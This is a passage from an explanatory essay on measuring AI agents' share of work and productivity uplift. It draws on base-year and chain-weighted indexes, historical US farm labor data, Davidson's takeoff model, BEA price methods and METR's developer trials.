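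The thresholds are higher if returned work counts by value. If that work is valued at a fifth of its human labor cost, $r$ must exceed 2.5 instead of 0.5 when agents do half of the old work, and 16 instead of 3.2 when they do 80%. The invented team's 150 hours fall below the threshold, so the agents' share of value came to 44%.

### Weighting by the jobs of 1800

American farming is a useful test of these choices because machines changed the country's work far more than agents have changed AI development so far. *U.S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (Weiss 1992) estimates that 74.4% of the US labor force worked on farms in 1800, while an older series by the economist Stanley Lebergott gives 83.3%. The estimates differ partly because Lebergott assumed that nearly nine in ten enslaved people aged ten and over in rural areas farmed, while Weiss used county records from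 1820 and 1840 to put the figure at around three-quarters. Weiss and Lebergott also corrected gaps in the early censuses differently. The weights in this example are therefore uncertain by about nine points.

Farming's share of the labor force was still 38.8% in 1900 and had fallen to 1.7% by 1990, according to the US Department of Agriculture (2012). A Wealth of Common Sense's *The U.S. Labor Force Over the Past 150 Years* (2025) puts it below 2% today. The department attributes the decline to economic conditions and the end of the westward expansion of farming as well as to machines. Between 1800 and 1860, by Weiss's figures, the share fell to 55.8% even though the number of farm workers grew almost fivefold, from about 1.3 million to 6.3 million.

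Suppose somebody in 1800 had asked how much of American work machines would one day do. If machines took over all the farm work of 1800 and none of the other work, that year's job mix would give an automated share of 74% or 83%. That is a reasonable description of 1800's work, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast that three-quarters of Americans would have nothing to do, because people moved to other work.

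For historical weights to be too low, machines must do extra work equal to 2.2 times everything a workforce of the same size did in 1800, or 4.2 times with Lebergott's figure. Measured in human-equivalent hours, they easily do. A modern phone can do more additions in a minute than all 1.7 million American workers of 1800 could have done by hand in a day. If we count that arithmetic by the hours people would have needed to do it, machines do nearly 100% of today's work.

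Weighting today's work by what it would cost people to do it would tell us almost nothing, because the automated share would have been close to 100% decades ago too, whatever people did all day. The sums behind a video game would cost an enormous amount to do by hand, but each is worth so little that nobody would pay clerks to do them. Weighting by the jobs people hold today has the opposite problem, since it credits machines with at most 2% for taking over nearly all of farming. Weights from 1800 at least give a fair record of how much of the old work people no longer had to do.

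Historical weights also leave out work that didn't exist when the tickets were written. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes a 2019 paper by economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation pushes workers out of old tasks, while new tasks that people do better than machines restore demand for labor. Zaruko's *The Full Picture* credits a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues with finding that 60% of US workers hold jobs that did not exist in 1940. Growth in new work for people raises $g$ and can make the old weights too high.

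Farming may be a poor guide to how long this shift to other work lasts, however. Tractors could not do the office jobs that former farm workers took, but agents may well learn to do the design and checking work that engineers are moving into. People could then have to move again before that work had grown very large.

### Forecasts with a base year

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used weights from a fixed year for a much larger question than one team's tickets. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He counted a task only if organizations could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI companies also had to be able to run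 enough copies to replace the people doing it. His best guess was about three years for the whole economy and five for research and development in software and hardware.

Weighting tasks by a base year makes each percentage stand for a fixed amount of work. World GDP was about $100 trillion, and roughly half of it went to human labor, so automating 20% of that labor would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson expects the automated tasks to make up a smaller share of GDP once AI does them cheaply, as economists have long observed when one sector becomes much more productive than the others. If the weights were updated every year, AI could take over more and more of the old work while its measured share stayed the same.

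Davidson acknowledges the disadvantage in a footnote, saying that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, that new ones appear over time, and that AI will contribute to this. He also notes that the percentage would be hard to measure in practice and that someone has to choose the cost at which AI must do the tasks.

These problems probably did little harm to Davidson's main result. His end point is AI that could replace all human cognitive output, including new work, so the weights no longer matter there. They do matter for the 20% starting point, which he calls fairly arbitrary. With a full-time human workforce and returned work equal to 10% of the old total, AI would reach 20% of the new mix when it could do only 15% of the old one. The transition would then appear to start earlier and last longer. But his 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the whole economy was 0.3 to 20 years, which is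 far wider than any likely error from the weights.

A limitation he lists that is more relevant to AI development is that his model assumes people move to other work immediately when AI automates their tasks. He expected delays in practice to slow AI progress, since fewer people would be improving AI in the meantime. The delays would also hold back $g$, so AI's share of the work actually done would temporarily be higher than the model's assumptions imply.

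Other descriptions of the forecast changed the weights. An online summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, weights by economic value in 2022, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* weights by each task's share of output in 2020. The two-year gap makes little difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the starting point as AI that can do "20% of all human jobs (weighted by economic value)". That leaves out the year, so a reader in 2030 could apply the 20% to that year's jobs. It also replaces tasks with jobs, although AI that could do a fifth of the tasks in every job might not be able to do any whole job.

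More recent work relies less on such shares. Cunningham and colleagues describe Davidson's framework as an early formal model of how AI progress might accelerate, and build their own on a theory that Davidson and others published in 2026. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration, described earlier, doesn't require a list of tasks. The share of tasks that AI leads could still be evidence of how strongly research effort rises with AI capabilities, which is one part of the test, but only if a rising share means faster research.

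Epoch AI wants such a share, but says forecasters would need to know which tasks AI must automate to set off an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI capabilities driven by AI research. A base year can't identify those tasks, some of which may be new. Epoch AI proposes adding tasks that it missed and re-rating the list as AI improves. If it does both at once, a change in the share could come from better AI or from a longer list.

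## How to build weights that allow for the change

Epoch AI's share could change because AI got better or because the list got longer. A tester can separate the two by keeping two lists. One is a fixed sample of the work the team did before agents. The other is a sample of the work the team does now, including returned work, and the tester redraws it every few months. The hard part is mostly filling the new list and deciding how much each item counts.

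### Choosing the unit and finding skipped work

The unit should depend on the question. A manager who wants to know how much of last year's work people no longer do needs hours in the old task mix, while a forecaster of research speed needs value. The invented team's share ranged from 9% to 67% depending on the unit, so it is best to choose the unit before collecting any data. The choice also determines what to record. Timesheets already include hours, but if nobody notes what a dashboard is worth when the team decides to skip it, a guess made two years later will be unreliable.

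Current tickets already include work that the team used to skip and now does. To forecast which skipped work the team will take on next, the tester also needs a list of what the team still skips. Stale and refused tickets are the obvious place to start, though most refusals are no use. If the team's refusals resemble the GitHub issues that Curtis and colleagues read, only about 11% will be due to difficulty or cost.

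Ablations that reviewers requested but nobody ran are probably a better source, because the reviewer has already described the experiment and given a reason for it. Conference authors usually comply with such requests, as Abramovich and Chechik found in 41 of 50 papers. Unrun requests are probably more common in internal reviews, where a colleague can't reject the paper and may only be told "good idea". Lists of deferred maintenance add outdated libraries, missing documentation and tests that fail at random. Some wishes never reach any list, so it helps to ask each engineer now and then what they wanted last week but didn't write down.

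The tester should record why the team skipped each item, because the reason determines whether cheaper agents make the work more likely to get done. If the team skipped forty hours of test writing because it was dull, agents may do it soon. An ablation that needs $200,000 of compute won't get done soon, and one that is waiting for the only person who understands the training code will get done when she has time to review it. If nobody needed the result, the item should come off the list. A backlog can also be many times larger than a month's finished work, so a tester who reads one in ten of its tickets must count each usable one ten times.

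### Which items return at which cost

A single estimate of agent cost hides how much depends on it. Take the invented list of tests, dashboard, small ablation and refactor, and suppose that the time people spend specifying, reviewing and maintaining agents' work turns out to be higher or lower than expected:

| People's time per task, compared with the estimate | Tasks that return | Human-equivalent hours | Value |
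|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | Small ablation | 12 | $1,500 |
| Twice as much | Small ablation, tests, dashboard | 60 | $4,000 |
| As estimated | Small ablation, tests, dashboard | 60 | $4,000 |
| Half as much | All four | 160 | $14,000 |

Doubling the time changes nothing, but halving it brings back the refactor and nearly triples the hours. A forecast that gave only the middle figure would not show how close this one large job is to being worthwhile.

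People's time is also the hardest cost to measure. In a note on the limits of its task-length measurements, METR (2026) says that calculating a speedup requires knowing how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, which takes something like screen recordings or detailed logs from a coding tool. It also warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Some critical, hard-to-check tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating.

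The success rate depends on how much help the person gives. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours when programs sent the requests through Anthropic's API. In conversations on claude.ai, where people can correct it along the way, Anthropic estimated that the rate would stay above 50% for tasks of up to around 19 hours. Newer models will do better, but the tester still has to measure success and supervision together, because a success rate from people who corrected the agent every few minutes can't be combined with a cost that assumes light supervision.

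### Scoring two baskets

Suppose the invented team has kept last year's agent, which can write tests but not other code, and can do 30 of the 150 hours of returned work. The tester runs both agents on both baskets and counts human-equivalent hours:

| | Old basket (100 hours) | New basket (300 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 10% | 13% |
| This year's agent | 50% | 67% |

Comparing last year's agent on last year's work with this year's agent on this year's work would show a rise from 10% to 67%. On the old basket, better agents account for 40 points of that rise and the change in work for the other 17. On the new basket, better agents account for about 53 points and the change in work for only 3. Neither split is more correct, so it is worth publishing all four numbers. To do that, the tester has to run last year's agent on the new basket before the company that makes it switches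 it off. Old tickets from public code may also be in the newer agent's training data, which would inflate its score on the old basket.

The weights in an existing test suite may not reflect anyone's mix of work. When METR (2026) estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, it groups related tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times, which keeps one large family from dominating the result. A company that wants to estimate its own automated share from such a suite has to replace those weights with ones from its own records.

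### Averaging the two baskets

Some readers will want one number. For uplift, the standard choice is the Fisher index, named after the economist Irving Fisher, which is the geometric mean of the two estimates:

$$U_{\text{Fisher}} = \sqrt{U_{\text{old}} \times U_{\text{new}}}$$

In METR's two examples of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, this gives $\sqrt{4/3 \times 3/2} = 1.41$ and $\sqrt{5/3 \times 3} = 2.24$, which exactly match the gains in value of +41% and +124%. They match because METR's formula for value leads the engineer to spend half the day on each kind of work. If AI makes pull requests $\beta$ times as fast, uplift is then $2\beta/(1+\beta)$ on old tasks and $(1+\beta)/2$ on new tasks. The product of the two is $\beta$, and value rises by a factor of $\sqrt{\beta}$.

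With other proportions the match is only approximate. Suppose the engineer spends a fifth of the day on pull requests both before and after AI makes them five times as fast. Uplift is 1.19 on old tasks and 1.8 on new ones, so the Fisher index is 1.46. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which fits this behavior, gives a true gain of $5^{0.2}$, or 1.38. The eight-point error is tolerable because the two baskets alone only place the gain between 19% and 80%.

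The Fisher index is unreliable when the team did almost none of a task before. Each of the thirty dashboards is worth half an hour, would take eight hours by hand and now takes 15 minutes. In a 100-hour week, the team spends 7.5 hours on dashboards and 92.5 on other work that AI doesn't affect. Uplift on old tasks is 1, since the old list had no dashboards. The new list would have taken 332.5 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 3.3 and the Fisher index is 1.82. That implies an 82% gain, but the dashboards are worth only 15 hours in total, so the team is 7.5% better off.

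For tasks like these, the tester should replace the hours the task would take by hand with its reservation price, the most time the team would have given up for it. With a reservation price of half an hour per dashboard, uplift on new tasks is 1.075, which is the right answer. Averaging that with the uplift on the old basket would halve the gain. So the Fisher index suits work that the team did in both periods, but returned tasks need their own reservation prices.

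The geometric mean also works only for uplift, not for automated shares. The team's two automated shares, 50% and 67%, have a geometric mean of 58%, which is neither the share of the old work that agents can do nor the share of the present work that they do.

### How US statisticians dealt with cheap computers

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates the country's GDP, faced a similar problem with computers. Real GDP measures how much an economy produces, with price changes removed. Adding computers to potato chips requires a price for each, and for decades BEA used one base year's prices for the whole series. In a count of human-equivalent hours, the hours a task takes by hand serve as its old price. A team that uses those hours to value today's work is doing what BEA did when it valued new computers at old prices.

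*Chain-weighting*, published in December 1995 by Steindel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows how base-year prices can distort measured output. Suppose a factory makes widgets and can switch to computers by turning a knob. Computers cost more than widgets in the base year, but the two now sell for the same price. If the owner switches, output measured in base-year prices rises although nothing of importance has changed. A team that weights jobs by how long they would take a person gets the same false gain when it moves an agent from a $500 job that would take eight hours to a $500 job that would take 40.

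BEA introduced a price index for computers in 1985 that took their improving quality into account, and the distortion became too large to ignore. According to *Alternative Measures of Real GNP*, computer prices fell by about 15% a year from 1982 to 1988, and moving the base year from 1982 to 1987 lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated how fast the US economy grew in 1998 using the prices of different years:

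| Base year for prices | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Whelan, a Federal Reserve economist, made these calculations and says they understate the effect because he used broader categories than BEA does. With 1992 prices his method gives 5.5%, while BEA's unpublished figure is 6.6%. He also objects to the comparison itself. The extra computers of 1998 would have been enormously valuable at 1992 prices, but nobody would have made or bought so many at those prices. Cunningham and Whitfill make the same objection to counting Cadillac tasks by the time they used to take.

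In 1996, BEA switched to a chain index, which calculates each year's growth once with the previous year's prices and once with the current year's, then takes the geometric mean of the two. In a note that accompanies Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, Jack Triplett explains the averaging with a country that produces only fruit. The price of oranges doubles, and people buy 20 instead of 30. The price of apples rises by a quarter, and people buy 20 instead of 10. Fruit output grows by 20% at the first year's prices and by 6% at the second year's. Both sets of prices are equally valid, so the index uses the geometric mean, which is 13%.

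BEA then multiplies the yearly growth rates together, so no year's growth depends on prices from decades earlier. In Steindel's example, an economy makes chips and computers, and every five years the number of computers doubles and their price halves. Over fifteen years, the economy grows by 253% in first-year prices and by 53% in last-year prices. A simplified chain with three links gives 108%.

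### Chain-linking a task suite

The same method works for uplift. Each time the tester draws a new sample, the old basket is the previous sample, and the question is how much faster the newer agents do the tasks in each of the two samples. Multiplying the Fisher indexes for all the intervals gives the uplift since the start:

$$U_{\text{chain}} = \prod_k \sqrt{U_{\text{old},k} \times U_{\text{new},k}}$$

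Here $k$ numbers the intervals. Short intervals help because less changes in each one. The team that wanted six ablations gained 30 hours when the time for each fell from 12 hours to one. Comparing only the start and end puts that gain between 11 and 66 hours. Suppose instead that the tester samples when an ablation takes 12, 8, 5 and 1 hours, and the team runs one, two, three and six ablations at those points. Adding up the limits for each interval narrows the range to 22 to 41 hours.

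Chain-linking can also remove most of the overestimate for the dashboards. Suppose the tester takes samples when a dashboard needs eight hours, two hours, 36 minutes and 15 minutes. The team builds none until the last sample, so only the final drop of 21 minutes counts, and thirty dashboards show a gain of at most 10.5 hours instead of 232.5. The true gain is 7.5. But if one new model cuts the time from eight hours to 15 minutes between two samples, there is only one link and the full overestimate returns. Such jumps may be common with agents, as in Cunningham and Whitfill's case of the apps that became worth building only when a model could produce one from a single request. For these jumps, the tester needs the estimates of which items return as the time to build them falls.

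Drawing a new sample every quarter seems reasonable. BEA used to move its base year about every five years, and Whelan estimates that this would have led to later revisions of over two percentage points in recent growth rates. AI work changes faster than that. Among Claude Code users, bug fixing fell from 33% of sessions to 19% in about six months, so a yearly sample looks too slow. Monthly samples would pick up ordinary swings, such as a team spending all of March preparing a release.

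When figures are chained, the parts no longer add up to the total, which surprised many economists. In Whelan's example, an analyst subtracts real computer output from real GDP and finds that the rest of the economy grew only 2.1% a year from 1996 to 1998, against 3.8% for the whole. The subtraction is invalid and makes growth outside computing look far too slow. Subtracting returned work from a team's chained total would be the same mistake. The frozen old basket doesn't have this problem, since its categories always add up to 100%.

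### Change inside a category

Updating category weights doesn't help if the tasks inside a category change. GDP statistics had a similar problem. The Bureau of Economic Analysis acknowledged in 1997 that its chain indexes account for people switching between categories of goods but not within them, because the detailed consumer price indexes it used for about three-quarters of consumer spending still had this substitution bias.

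The clearest case in AI research is Tamkin and McCrory's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025), which estimates a 17% productivity gain. They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. The tasks averaged about 90 minutes without Claude, and the estimated time saving was 80%, which they applied to whole O\*NET tasks. METR's second example of the problem is a request to write a memo from user-supplied source material. The closest O\*NET task is preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". People may spend the same total time on such documents as before while writing many more of the memos that Claude handles well, and an 80% saving on those memos is little evidence of the saving on invoices.

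The Decoder reports that Anthropic later halved its productivity estimate after counting Claude's failures. The new estimate is more realistic, but it can correct only for requests that people sent to Claude, not for work under the same heading that they never sent.

In an invented example, a team used to spend 20 hours a week on experiments, running two large ones that took ten hours each. Now it runs one large experiment and 40 small ablations. Each ablation takes somebody 15 minutes with an agent and would have taken three hours by hand. The category still fills 20 hours, so its weight hasn't changed, but agents now do 120 of its 130 human-equivalent hours, or 92%. An analyst who multiplies the old 20 hours by 92% would conclude that agents now do about 18 hours of the old work, when they do none of it.

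The tester can allow for the change by keeping individual tasks from each period instead of category totals, then giving the agent old and new tickets under the same heading and comparing the results. If the agent completes 0% of the old experiments and 92% of the new ones, the heading covers two kinds of work and the tester should split it. Doing this for all 378 of Anthropic's headings would take a lot of testing, but it is probably enough to check the headings with the most hours and those where agent use has grown fastest.

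### Why a fresh sample is also biased

People's choices distort samples of today's work. METR (2026) ran into this when it repeated its trial of developer speed. Starting in August 2025, it recruited ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task the developers planned to do. The data covers more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

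| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI made the developers slower in the first trial and seems to have made them faster in the second, though both confidence intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR doesn't trust the new estimates much. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. METR thinks the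 results are likely to understate the true speedup, although the refusals involved a minority of developers and tasks.

Returned work is especially likely to be missing from such a trial. METR has suggested that the tasks in its trials were plausibly ones that people would choose at a cost between the cost with AI and the cost without it. A developer who knows that a coin will decide between agent and hand, and who must finish the task either way, will submit it only if it is worth more than the average of the two costs. On the invented list, the dashboard is worth $500 against an average cost of $685, and the tests are worth $2,000 against $3,350, so neither would be submitted. Only the bug fix and the small ablation qualify, and they make up 18 of the 66 human-equivalent hours of work that the team would do with agents.

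Agent logs are biased the other way, because people send agents the work that agents are good at. A log therefore contains too much returned work and a trial contains too little, but a tester who has both can at least see how much they differ. Timing has also become less reliable. Some of METR's developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

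METR is considering several changes, including shorter and better-paid experiments, and giving people fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. Fixed tasks suit the two-basket method well because, if the tester draws them at random from the old basket, the new basket and the list of skipped work, nobody can hold back the ones that are painful to do by hand. The drawback is that somebody would have to spend 40 hours on tests that nobody thought worth 40 hours. METR also expects such trials to get more expensive as the gap between working with and without AI widens.

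### Asking people and slowing them down

An easier way to find returned work is to ask two questions whenever somebody opens a ticket. Would we do this if we had no agents? If not, how many hours would we give up to have it? The second answer is a reservation price, which the new basket needs. Asking about one ticket at a time is better than the approach in Anthropic's survey, which asked about work that wouldn't have happened otherwise across everything a person did with Claude, in bands 20 points wide. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity inside the company about value, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI spending pays off. They may also be less attached to a particular dashboard than the person who asked for it.

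Answers to hypothetical questions are still weak evidence. METR asked its 349 respondents what they would sacrifice to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. Some people named more than their estimated pay. Claude estimated the salaries from employer and location, and employees don't receive most of the value of their work. METR suggests taking AI away from some people for a month instead. That would also show which tasks a team still does without agents today, which tickets from 2023 can't show. But people might save their agent work for the next month.

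Cunningham's artificial delay requires less. A company could add a random wait to some requests and count how many requests people still make at each delay. Suppose a team makes 100 requests a week with no delay, 80 with a delay of five minutes, 55 with 15 minutes and 30 with an hour. The value of each of the 70 tasks that disappear exceeds the time it takes now by less than an hour. Adding up the lower and upper limits for each task gives a total gain of between 8 and 33 hours. If each task would have taken three hours by hand, counting human-equivalent hours would give 210.

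The delay has to take up the person's attention, which is presumably why Cunningham suggests solving CAPTCHAs. During an ordinary wait, people will do another task, as METR's developers did, and may not drop any tasks. People will also combine five small requests into one to go through the delay only once, so the tester has to count tasks instead of requests. A task dropped on Monday may come back on Friday, so the trial should last several weeks. The method also measures what a task is worth to the person who asks for it, which may be more than it is worth to the company, as with a dashboard that looks good in demonstrations.

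The delay also shows only that each of the 30 remaining requests is worth at least an hour more than it costs, and some may be worth weeks. Measuring their value would require delays long enough to hold up the team's most important work, so what managers say they would have given up for these requests is better evidence.
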